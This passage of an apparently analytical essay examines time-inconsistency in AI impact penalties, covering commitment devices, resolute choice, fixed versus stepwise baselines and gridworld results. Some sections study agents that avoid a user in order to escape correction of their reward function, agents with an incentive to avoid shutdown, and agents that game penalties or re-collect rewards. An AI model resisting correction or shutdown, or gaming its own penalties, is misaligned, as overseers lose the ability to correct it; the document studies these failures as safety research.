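Nayebi avoids the search over policies. Each auxiliary utility in his penalty is a score between 0 and 1 for the state itself, and the penalty compares the expected score before and after the action. If the score were 1 on the red button and 0 everywhere else, the robot could walk directly to the blue button without any penalty, so it would gain nothing from the block. One of his suggested scores records whether the off-switch works, meaning whether the agent would shut down if it waited and a human told it to. This score depends on a hypothetical, but only on one particular sequence of moves, so an agent can't improve it by giving up unrelated options.

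The drawback is that a score of this kind doesn't change when the robot comes within one step of the red button. Attainable utility does change, because it depends on what the robot could do next. The same dependence makes it possible to detect an agent that has gained the means to do harm but hasn't yet used them. A designer who removes this dependence has to list the worrying abilities separately, as Nayebi does with the off-switch.

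### A comparison with temptation

The woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's lunch example, like the robot, would give something up to remove an option she would not choose. Her cost of self-control depends on the most tempting dish on the menu, and the robot's penalty contains a similar maximum over everything it could do about the red button. In both cases only the best unused option matters, so if two passages led south to the red button, blocking the longer one would gain the robot nothing, just as removing the second most tempting dish would not help the woman.

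Unlike the woman, who suffers according to how strong the temptation is, the robot is penalised for changes in its ability. She suffers even if the hamburger has been on the menu all along, whereas the robot can stand still forever within reach of the red button and incur no penalty. Removing the temptation only benefits her, but the robot incurs a penalty when it blocks itself, because losing an ability is also a change. The hamburger also attracts her, while nothing in the robot's reward attracts it to the red button.

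The comparison is even less accurate when there are several auxiliary goals. Gul and Pesendorfer assume *Set Betweenness*, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. They recognise that this assumption would fail if temptation were cumulative, making the combined menu worse than both A and B.

An attainable utility penalty is cumulative in this way because it adds up a separate maximum for each goal. Suppose the corridor also has a green button three squares north of the midpoint, with its own auxiliary goal, and the blue button is worth 10. The direct route is then worth 1.07 to a robot that the designer builds without the ability to go north, and the same to one built without the ability to go south. It is worth only 0.47 to a robot that can go both ways.

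The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that Set Betweenness also excludes plausible kinds of temptation in people. One of the axioms they propose instead is that, given any menu, a person would like to commit to some single item on it. The robot fits this axiom better, because if the designer built it so that it could only walk directly to the blue button, it would incur no penalties and score 1.68.

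In *Uphill self-control*, Noor and Takeoka (2010) keep Set Betweenness but make each additional unit of temptation harder to resist than the last. A designer could shape an impact penalty in the same way, for example by squaring each change. In the original corridor, with the blue button worth 2 again, squaring makes the 12-turn block less attractive, because the block is one large change and the walk is eight small ones. The most the robot would give up for the block falls from 0.16 to 0.02. But if the robot can lengthen the block one turn at a time, it can divide that change into small ones too, and it would give up 0.04.

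The model also suggests how an observer could recognise this kind of agent. Gul and Pesendorfer note in their 2002 paper that models of changing preferences do not allow for self-control, in which a person would rather not have an option but resists it when it is available. If an observer offers the agent every option and the agent ignores the one it would have paid to remove, a change of preference doesn't explain the payment. The robot goes past the passage to the red button without turning south, whether or not the passage is blocked.

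In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing the temptation makes the woman unambiguously better off, because resisting it was a real burden to her. But the robot's penalty represents possible harm to others, so a five-turn block that has worn off by the time the robot could use the red button protects nobody.

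## What commitment solves and what it costs

The self-blocking robot gives up moves it would never make. A sophisticated planner at the front door has a better reason to bind itself, because it wants to close the door on its way out but knows that it won't. The *value of commitment* is the committed planner's result minus the sophisticated planner's, both scored by the first self. This is the most the sophisticated planner would give up for a reliable way to bind itself.

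| Problem | Value of commitment | Naive planner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Door, reward 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Door, reward 10 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Walk | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − (−12) = 16 |
| Water tank | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

In the door example, commitment is worth at most 2, however large the reward. If the reward is large, the agent leaves the house even without commitment, so commitment only saves the penalty of 3 for the open door and adds the effort of 1 for closing it. In the walk example, commitment is worth nothing, because the sophisticated planner gets the same result as the committed planner by waiting.

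### Why a naive planner would pay nothing

The right-hand column shows how much a designer could gain by binding a naive planner, but the planner itself expects to gain nothing. In Hu and Zhou's definitions, a naive agent and a committed agent solve the same problem at the start and choose the same plan. The naive walker therefore expects a value of 4 whether or not it is bound, and it turns down commitment if that means giving up any value.

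An agent that declines every offer of commitment may be time-consistent, or it may be completely naive about its future choices. The walker has the most to gain from commitment but would never ask for it, so a designer who waited for a request would never help it.

### Plans, ropes and bonds

In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices more expensive, or impossible. Its main purpose must be to help her carry out a plan she might otherwise abandon. By this definition, the robot's block is not a commitment device, because the robot would walk the same squares without it.

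The simplest way for a machine to commit is to plan once and never replan. Lesmana and Pun warn that the best plan can be hard to find, because Bellman's principle fails and checking every plan soon takes too long. This is a serious obstacle for an investor who dislikes variance, but a much smaller one for an agent with a restarted penalty, because if the agent keeps the forecast it made at the start, the rest is an ordinary planning problem that standard methods can solve.

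Another method is to remove the tempting option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them unrestrained and then sail home. A naive Ulysses tries to do this and stays on their island forever. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, so he gets home but suffers some humiliation.

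A commitment device that removes one bad option may leave another. Suppose the agent at the door clips itself to a tether that releases it only when the door is shut. If the reward is 10, closing the door from the doorstep is worth 6 and standing there is worth 0, so the agent closes the door and goes. If the reward is 2, closing the door is worth −2, so the agent would stand on the doorstep indefinitely with the door open. A sophisticated planner foresees this and stays at home, so it gains nothing from the tether, although commitment would be worth 1.

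With a bond, the agent keeps all its options but forfeits an amount B if the door ends up open. On the doorstep, it prefers the open door by a margin of 4, so it closes the door if B is greater than 4. It then keeps the bond, so the arrangement costs it nothing.

A bond too small to change the agent's behaviour is worse than no bond. With B at 3 and a reward of 10, the agent still leaves the door open, and the first self scores the result as 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, compared with 7 without the bond. A sophisticated planner would refuse such a bond, but a planner that underestimated its later reluctance might accept it. Bryan and colleagues describe the same risk for a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training session. If running is unpleasant enough, she walks anyway and loses the money.

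### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can keep to a plan without anything forcing it to. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan it judges best at the start and then follows it.

He argues in part that binding uses up resources that both the earlier and the later self value. Suppose a device that forces the agent to close the door lowers the trip's value by 1.5. With a reward of 10, the whole trip has these values, which include the deduction in both columns.

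| Plan | Judged indoors | Judged on the doorstep |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door by resolve | 9 | 6 |
| Close the door because the device forces it | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave the door open | 7 | 10 |

Both selves would rather the agent close the door by resolve than be forced to by a commitment device. But an agent that relies on resolve has no such device, so once it is on the doorstep it can still leave the door open and get 10.

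The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection, questioning whether an agent can count on choosing against its own preferences to honour an old plan. It compares doing so to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already invested in it. It also notes that defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind an agent whose preferences are stable but violate an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The agent on the doorstep is more like Ulysses, because its ranking of the final outcomes has changed.

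One reply is that resolving to do something creates a new reason to do it. Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions* compares resolutions to promises and argues that it can be rational to keep a resolution even after temptation has changed a person's preferences or judgement. Critics object that people could then make any action rational just by resolving to do it, and Sun's account is meant to answer this objection too.

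The new reason would have to outweigh a difference of 4 at the door. If the agent's reward includes a bonus of 5 for keeping its resolutions, closing the door is worth 11 and leaving it open is worth 10. The bonus works like a bond that the agent forfeits by leaving the door open, except that nobody collects it. But an agent that closes the door to get the bonus is no longer acting against its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people: if someone cares about honouring commitments, her preferences at the time should reflect that.

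The encyclopedia also suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be imagining later moments at which the agent isn't free to choose. That changes the question for a person, but it is a design option for a machine, since a programmer can make it carry out a stored plan without consulting its current ranking. The later self then needs no reason to comply, but the agent is back to planning once and never replanning.

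Resoluteness would protect an agent from some money pumps. In the April job, a resolute worker would give up half an hour to move the work to 1 April and then refuse to move it back. By his February standard, this counts as 0.5 + 5.6 = 6.1 hours, less than the 6.4 he faced before the first offer. Gustafsson (2022) counts resolute choice among the influential objections to money-pump arguments and devotes a section of *Money-Pump Arguments* to arguing against it.

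### Problems that commitment leaves in place

Commitment helps only where an earlier self and a later self disagree. Under a per-step penalty with absolute differences, the agent prefers to leave the door open both when it is indoors and when it is on the doorstep, so the value of commitment is zero. If a designer commits this agent to the plan the agent judges best, it will leave the door open. The agent driving from A to B would likewise commit itself to hitting the pedestrian. A designer could force the first agent to follow the designer's plan and close the door, but the agent would give up as much as 4 to escape that plan.

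Commitment also preserves the first self's mistakes. The robot with the reversibility penalty planned to take both shortcuts and break two vases, for a score of 0.2. A sophisticated version foresees that it would stop after one shortcut, the option it ranks last, so it takes neither. Commitment would gain this robot 0.2 and lead it to break two of the household's vases. Similarly, only the committed version of the rolling-window agent went ahead when the harm was 6.

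Whether binding is good for a person depends on which of her selves is better informed. Bryan and colleagues point out that when the runner signs the contract, she may have forgotten how much running hurts, and may realise it only once she is on the road. Her choices alone don't reveal which judgement is right. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* argues that a later self with more information may still use it badly, for example by giving too much weight to recent feelings. The agent at the door is a simpler case because it learns nothing between the two decisions, so its later judgement is no better informed.

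### When something unexpected happens

That changes if the agent can learn something on the way. Suppose that when it steps outside, there is a 0.25 probability that it finds the household's cat has slipped out. By the first self's values, the reward for the trip is 10 and the penalty for shutting the cat out is 12.

| Arrangement | No cat | Cat outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, door left open | 7 | 7 | 7 |
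| Bound to close the door | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| Bond of 5 | 9 | 2 | 7.25 |
| Bound to close it unless the cat is out | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |

If the probability that the cat is outside is above 1/6, binding the agent to close the door whatever happens is worse than not binding it at all. The bond does better because the agent can break it by forfeiting 5. The agent closes the door to keep the 5 if the cat is not outside, and leaves it open if the cat is.

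The best arrangement is a plan that already allows for the cat. A committed planner can bind itself to such a plan if it has thought of the possibility and if whatever enforces the plan can check where the cat is. Otherwise the planner learns about the cat too late to act on it. An agent that had never considered cats would value the rigid commitment at 9 and might give something up to get it. Lesmana and Pun add that the longer the plan runs, the further the world is likely to depart from what the agent expected. They would therefore rather keep plans open to review when an agent learns while acting on someone's behalf.

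Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a saver who knows she will be tempted to overspend but won't know how urgent her spending is until the time comes. Nobody else can verify that urgency, so she can't avoid the temptation altogether by signing a contract that covers each case. The best compromise between commitment and flexibility always includes a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions, this minimum is the only restriction she needs.

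How much freedom she should have depends on the strength of the temptation. Suppose a unit of spending turns out to be worth either 0.8 or 1.2 times its usual value, a ratio of 2/3. Amador and colleagues show that if her present bias β is 2/3 or less, the best rule makes her save the same amount in both cases. If β is higher, the rule should let her spend more when the need is greater. A similar one-sided limit would suit the naive walker. If the designer forbids it to go past square 2, it stops where its first self wanted, and it can still stop earlier if it finds a reason to.

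Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, calculates how easily uncertainty can outweigh the benefit of binding. In the main example, a person with a β of 0.7 has to do an hour's chore. Each day, the chore's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $40, and each day of delay costs $5. If she binds herself to do it on the first day, she pays $20 on average. If she leaves the choice to her later selves, they wait for a day when the chore costs less than about $15. They wait longer than she would like, but the average total, including the delay, is only about $16. She therefore declines to bind herself even though binding is free.

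If each day of delay costs $15 instead, freedom costs her about $21.30 on average, so binding saves $1.30. A $5 fee to set up the contract would exceed that saving. Partial naivety further weakens the demand for commitment. With Laibson's formula, a free commitment appeals to a fully sophisticated person when the daily cost of delay is between about $11 and $37. If she believes her β is 0.85, the range shrinks to between $15 and $27, and it disappears if she is completely naive. Laibson offers this as an explanation of why people so rarely buy commitment. In most experiments, only a minority choose to bind themselves, and few will pay much to do so.

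### The penalty for binding

An agent with an impact penalty may also be penalised for binding itself, because doing so changes the world. Suppose fitting the tether to the door carries a penalty of c. With a reward of 10, commitment is worth 2, so the agent fits the tether only if c is less than 2.

Changing β, the penalty per unit of impact, doesn't solve this, because it scales the penalties for the tether and the open door by the same factor. If the distance measure rates the tether as a larger change than an open door, the agent will never fit the tether at any value of β.

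Once the tether is in place, it becomes part of the baseline, so the agent is penalised for removing it as well as for fitting it. That penalty is too small to stop the agent. On the doorstep, it would accept a penalty of up to 4 to be able to leave the door open, but it would have fitted the tether only if the penalty were below 2. Something other than the penalty, such as a lock, therefore has to hold the tether in place.

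When the penalty is based on attainable utility, the penalty for fitting the tether also depends on whether the designer counts gains, losses or both, as did the penalty when the robot blocked itself. Delegating work to another system can change which baseline applies to that work.

A designer can avoid most of these complications by putting the bond in the agent's reward function, where it changes nothing in the world. The ledger of past impacts can't serve this purpose because it doesn't record plans.

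### Agents that protect their current objective

An agent's objective can also change because a person corrects it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that judge the future by their current reward function. Such an agent is time-inconsistent because it may undo its own earlier work if a user later updates that function.

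An agent that *considers* time inconsistency predicts that its later selves will follow the updated reward function, and plans accordingly. An agent that *ignores* time inconsistency plans as if it would control all its later actions and keep its present reward function. These designs correspond roughly to the sophisticated and naive planners, respectively. However, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which similarly distinguished "realistic" from "ignorant" agents, notes that an agent could model the change correctly and still optimise as though it would not happen.

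The example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also alter the function by stepping on certain squares.

- A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds and then collects both.
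- The agent that considers time inconsistency keeps away from the user and from the squares that alter the function, and collects rocks.
- The agent that ignores time inconsistency doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

At the door, the value of commitment measured how much reward the agent would give up to do what the designer wanted, but in this gridworld it measures how much the agent would give up to escape the designer's control. Suppose the agent starts with a reward of 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, and that two rocks and one diamond are within reach. If it avoids the user, it brings in the rocks and scores 2. If it meets the user, its later selves bring in the diamond, which its first self scores as −1. It would therefore give up as much as 3 to avoid being corrected.

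Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only aim an agent of the considering type can have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function must not directly affect the rest of the world, must not carry information about how the world will develop, and must reward only the state of the world. If the first assumption fails, for example, the agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a related result, that an agent will not change its own utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so scores strictly higher by its present standards.

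This makes it hard to design an agent that both finishes what it starts and accepts correction. An agent that foresees its own later choices can see why it should commit to closing the door, but the same foresight gives it a reason to avoid anyone who might change its goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between an agent with this foresight and one without it depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The training method may determine which kind of agent results without the designer noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually goes on to take, may naturally produce agents that consider time inconsistency, while Q-learning may produce agents that ignore it.

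A designer could make the commitment narrow, so that it fixes only how the agent measures its impact and leaves the reward function open to correction. Letting the operators cancel a commitment is less straightforward, because a sophisticated agent that expects them to cancel it has a reason to avoid them, much as the rock collector avoids the user.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a way to remove the conflict. The designer can make the agent's goal to do what the user intended all along, and have it treat each correction as evidence of that intention. The agent's estimate of the intention may change, but its goal does not, so it has no need to bind its later self. In the gridworld, if the agent knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can. But it could also interrogate the user by force to get more evidence. It will also disregard any correction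 it judges uninformative, and it may judge wrongly if the designer has given it a poor model of how people correct mistakes.

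## Whether a fixed baseline removes the problem

A fixed baseline removes the cause of the reversal. If the agent always compares the world with its starting state, the open front door still counts as a change when the agent reaches the doorstep, so closing it still reduces the penalty. The agent therefore doesn't need to be committed in advance to closing the door. But it has to remember more, and fixed baselines bring back the interference and offsetting that the stepwise baseline avoids.

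### One reference point for every self

Under the restarted penalty, the agent at time t compares the final state with Iₜ, the state that would follow if it did nothing from t onward. With the initial inaction baseline, it always uses I₀, the forecast from the start:

Jₜ(p) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − β · D(s_T(p); I₀)

Jₜ₊₁(p) = rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − β · D(s_T(p); I₀)

The lines differ only by rₜ, which is the same for every plan still open at t + 1, so the ranking can't change. With the usual reward of 10 for reaching the store, the door example becomes:

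| Plan | Indoors | On the doorstep |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door | 10 − 1 − 0 = 9 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Leave it open | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |

The agent prefers closing the door by 2 points both times. The driver at the red light would brake for the same reason, since hitting the pedestrian would still count as a difference from the world in which the driver never set off.

The argument holds for any distance measure D, including those that caused reversals under the restarted penalty. For example, with a fixed baseline, the penalty for the robot that breaks a vase on each of two shortcuts stays at 1 after the first broken vase, whatever the robot does next. Taking the second shortcut is then worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and stopping is worth −1, so the robot breaks the second vase too, as it planned. The robot is consistent, but the household would have been better off if the robot had stopped after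 the first vase.

The designer can also apply the penalty at every step instead of once at the end. Suppose the trip lasts ten steps and each step with the door open carries a penalty of 1. If the agent closes the door after one step, the trip is worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, and if it never does, the trip is worth 0. On the doorstep, after incurring the first penalty, the agent values the two options at −1 and −9, so the difference is still 8.

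### A clock or some other memory

The initial inaction baseline changes as time passes, even though the agent's actions can't affect it. Vika points out that it is not Markovian, because to compute it the agent must know how many steps have passed since the start, and the current state may not include that information.

An agent that loses track of time can change its plan. Suppose a rain barrel starts empty and fills by 1 centimetre an hour, and a gardening robot has an objective that runs for ten hours. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each centimetre by which the final level differs from the baseline, and draining the barrel takes an effort of 1. At the start, the robot predicts that the level will reach 10 centimetres whatever else it does, so it plans to leave the barrel alone.

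After five hours the robot replans. It remembers that the barrel was empty at the start but has no clock, so it forecasts only the five hours that remain and gets a baseline of 5 centimetres. If it leaves the barrel alone, the level will reach 10 and the penalty will be 5. If it drains 5 centimetres now, it loses only 1, for the effort, so it drains the barrel. With a clock, it would have forecast all ten hours and valued draining at −6 and leaving the barrel alone at 0.

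The remedy is to include the time in the state. Each transition from one combination of state and time to the next then has a fixed penalty, so the ordinary proof of consistency applies. The penalty still depends on the date, but this is harmless, as it was for the value of the birthday champagne in Strotz's example. For the starting-state baseline, it is enough to add a record of the starting state instead of the time.

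In a world with chance events, a clock may not be enough. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where a human knocks over a vase one time in ten. They want the agent to leave the human alone when this happens and to avoid breaking the vase otherwise. The agent therefore has to compare its effect with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random numbers without the agent's actions. Nobody can do this outside a simulator, so the agent has to estimate what would have happened. If it changes its plan because new observations change that estimate, it is not being time-inconsistent.

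Their own design carries the imagined world along with the real one. Instead of a penalty, the agent receives an auxiliary reward for the future tasks it could still complete. After T steps, the designer compares it with a reference agent that has followed the default policy for the same T steps. If the agent is n steps from completing a future task and the reference agent is n′ steps away, the reward for that task is

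γ^max(n, n′)

With n = 5 and n′ = 3, the agent receives γ⁵. If n is 2 and n′ is still 3, it receives γ³, because it has to wait for the reference agent to finish too. It can't gain by keeping a task easy that would otherwise have become harder, so it has no reason to interfere. In a deterministic environment, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability when only losses of reachability are penalised.

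This memory increases the number of cases the agent has to distinguish. If a world has 100 states and an episode lasts 20 steps, an agent with a clock has to distinguish up to 2,000 combinations of state and time step. If it stores the imagined state instead, it has to distinguish up to 10,000 pairs of actual and imagined states.

### When the penalty and the task have different discount factors

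A fixed baseline and a clock still don't guarantee consistency if the agent discounts its penalty and its task reward at different rates, counting both from the present. Pitis (2023) proves a general result of this kind in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Under mild conditions, no rule can combine objectives with different discount factors into one consistent preference that ignores the past.

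In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00, playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and playing every day is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the three options.

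We can turn this into an example about impact. Suppose a robot spends each day either on its task, worth 0.5, or on tidying up, which avoids a penalty of 0.3 measured against a fixed baseline. If any mess clears itself overnight and the discount factors are Pitis's, the robot will plan to start tidying up tomorrow but never do it, even though the baseline doesn't move.

The simplest remedy is to use one discount factor for both objectives. Alternatively, the agent can keep a weight for each objective and multiply it every day by that objective's discount factor. It needs to store only these two weights, which are 0.5 and 0.9 after one day of play. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

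### Interference and offsetting in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues measured the drawbacks of fixed baselines in a later revision of their 2018 paper. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value for every action in every state of a small board. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored the agents with a performance function that the agents could not see, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

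They also tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the one that performed best. This makes the failures more convincing, because a score of 0 means none of the eight weights did better. The successes are less informative, because a designer who could measure true performance this way would need an impact penalty less.

In the Sushi environment, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal and could get there just as quickly without pushing the diner's dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agent removed the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either of the other two baselines, all the penalties scored close to 1.

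In the Vase environment, the agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt. With the initial inaction baseline, several penalties scored 0, because the agent collected the reward and put the vase back. Every penalty with the stepwise or starting-state baseline did well. The failures depended on the distance measure:

| Distance measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, initial inaction baseline |
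|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No interference | No offsetting |
| Unreachability, discounted | No interference | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Interference | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Interference | Offsetting |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interference | Offsetting |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Interference | Offsetting some of the time |
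| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Interference | Offsetting |

Unreachability, which penalises the agent only for becoming unable to return to the baseline, avoids interference in the Sushi environment by accident. The agent can't restore the starting position whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect its choices. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

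The undiscounted exceptions in Vase have a better explanation. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only permanent losses doesn't penalise it, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, saving the vase does incur a penalty, because the baseline's broken vase is now a few steps further away. If it is five steps away, at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the loss is only 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. But the agent has already collected its reward of 50 and has nothing else to gain, so even a tiny penalty makes it put the vase back, which is why lowering the penalty's weight didn't help. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the partial success of discounted attainable utility with losses only came from the learning algorithm failing to converge.

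The exceptions fail in other tests. In the box puzzle, an agent penalised using undiscounted unreachability pushes the box into the corner whichever baseline is used. An agent penalised using undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, handles the box well, but it disables the off-switch in another test when the baseline is initial inaction.

In experiments from 2020, the future-task design gave better results on interference. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with the initial inaction baseline. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, which had previously been calculated exactly, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with it. The experiments did not test whether the agent offsets the right things, because they included neither the front door nor the vase that needs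 rescuing.

### Why some offsetting is worth having

In the revised version of the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues counted offsetting as a fault and favoured the stepwise baseline, which prevents all offsetting. Vika's 2020 post instead treats this as a trade-off, because the stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to undo delayed harm.

Whether undoing an effect is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, whereas it rescues the vase to keep it safe. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, because in both the agent has changed the world from how it would otherwise have been.

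Vika therefore prefers the initial inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to protect the task's intended outcome, since it is reasonable to expect a designer to describe what a finished task looks like.

### Rewarding the finished task for as long as it lasts

To protect the vase in this way, the designer rewards every step at which it is intact, instead of paying once for the rescue. In the 20-step belt example, each step at which the vase differs from the initial inaction baseline carries a penalty of 1. The values of the three plans then depend on the reward per step:

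| Plan | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Take it off, keep it off | −8 | 2 | 22 |
| Take it off, put it back | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Putting the vase back is never the best plan on its own. If the reward per step is above 1, the agent rescues the vase and keeps it safe, and if it is below 1, the agent does not rescue it. Because the baseline stays fixed, an agent with a clock is also time-consistent.

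On AXRP, Krakovna acknowledged that the original Vase reward was poorly designed. In an early version, the agent kept pushing the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. The fix was to lay out the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the finished state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. In the last column, the rescue is worth 18 points more than leaving the vase alone, so the agent would accept up to 18 points of other damage to carry it out. Many tasks also have no finished state, because the agent earns its reward gradually. Finally, an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to avoid shutdown. If switching it off after step 10 ended both its rewards and its penalties, the agent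 would lose 10 points.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, doubted that designers could describe success fully enough. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done. All of this counts as impact against the initial inaction baseline, so the task reward would have to account for it. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

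Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would be free to undo its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. An agent sent to buy groceries could close the door it opened on the way out, but not return the groceries. The graph would have to exist before the agent could use it, and they leave open how the idea would work for tasks without a goal state.

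### Resetting the baseline at each reward

If the designer can't write such a reward, Vika suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The agent is then compared with a world in which it has done nothing since its last success. On the belt, the rescue earns 10 and restarts the forecast from a world where the vase is safely beside the belt. Leaving the vase there gives a total of 10. Putting it back means it is broken from step 5 onward, which adds 16 penalties and brings the total to −6.

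But a reset protects everything that is true when the reward arrives, including things the agent ought to undo. Suppose a robot borrows a neighbour's ladder to clean a gutter. The clean gutter earns 10, keeping the ladder carries a penalty of 3, and returning it takes an effort of 1. Ignoring the gutter's effect on the penalty, the robot values returning the ladder at 9 and keeping it at 7, so it plans to return it.

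When the gutter is clean, the robot receives its reward and the baseline restarts from a state in which the robot has the ladder. Returning the ladder is now worth −1 − 3 = −4, and keeping it is worth 0. The robot therefore keeps the ladder and fails the plan test in the same way as the agent on the doorstep.

This calculation assumes that the robot always plans against the current baseline. The designer can instead attach each penalty to a particular step and include the resets in the robot's model of the future. The robot then knows from the start that returning the ladder after the reset will carry a penalty. If it also incurs a penalty of 3 at the reset for having the ladder, it values keeping the ladder at 7 and returning it at 3. The robot is consistent because it never intends to return the ladder, but the neighbour still loses it.

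Vika's proposal assumes that rewards are rare and mark real successes. Designers often add small rewards along the way to speed up learning, and each would reset the baseline. A bonus for getting out of the house, for example, would reset it while the door was still open.

The proposal also requires an inaction rollout at every reset, to catch effects that have not yet appeared. I think the rollout is needed for visible damage too. An agent that breaks a vase at step 5 of 20 would normally incur 16 penalties. If a small reward at step 6 restarted the baseline, the agent would incur only two, so it would have a reason to seek out such a reward.

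### Sampling one baseline state or charging once at the start

Vika's other two suggestions are meant to make the initial inaction baseline Markovian, so that the agent doesn't need to track time. One is to forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from the start, pick a single state from that forecast at random, and use it as the baseline throughout. The agent then compares the world with the same state at every step, so it is consistent as long as the designer doesn't draw a new state each time the agent replans.

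Fixing the baseline at a sampled state gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Suppose the diner eats the sushi at step 3 of 20. If the sampled state comes from the first two steps, the dish is still there, and the agent still has the incentive to take it off the belt. If the state comes from a later step, the dish is already gone. The agent is then penalised at steps 1 and 2 because the dish still exists, and could avoid the penalty by destroying the dish immediately.

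The other suggestion is to apply a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. A commenter, Flo, asked how this would help, since the penalty would depend on the agent's whole policy. Vika replied that the designer could choose a number N at random, run both policies for N steps in a simulation and compare the results. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout requires predicting only what happens when the agent does nothing.

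An agent that replans can exploit this arrangement. Indoors, a policy of closing the door is worth 9 and leaving it open is worth 7, so the agent plans to close the door and avoids the penalty. By the time it reaches the doorstep, its penalty is already settled. Closing the door still takes an effort of 1 but no longer reduces the penalty, so it is worth −1, compared with 0 for leaving it open, and the agent leaves it open.

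Charging the agent again each time it replans would turn this into a restarted penalty. The single charge works if the agent can't replan, and it may also work with some training methods. A method that scores whole policies from the start would train the agent to close the door, because the rollout of any policy that leaves it open includes the open door. Q-learning values each action by the rewards that come after it, so it would train the agent on the doorstep to walk away without closing the door.

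### Self-restriction with a fixed baseline

Armstrong's robot would have a reason to block its own way to a red button it has no interest in pressing with either fixed baseline. An attainable utility penalty compares how well the agent could have reached the button from the baseline state with how well it could reach the button from its current state. A fixed baseline fixes only the first value. The robot can still change the second by limiting its own moves, and it gains by doing so whenever the route to its real goal would otherwise bring it closer to the red button than it was at the start.

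The robot is still time-consistent by the plan test, but with a fixed baseline it can no longer avoid most of the penalty by approaching the red button while a temporary block is in place. The penalty returns as soon as the block ends, because the robot is then better placed than at the start, and it continues for as long as the robot stays there.

### Agents with no clear start

In a gridworld, the fixed baseline starts at the beginning of the episode, but a household robot that runs for years has no such obvious starting point. The designer could choose the day of installation, but Krakovna objected on AXRP that the imagined world without the agent differs more and more from the real one, until the comparison no longer seems relevant.

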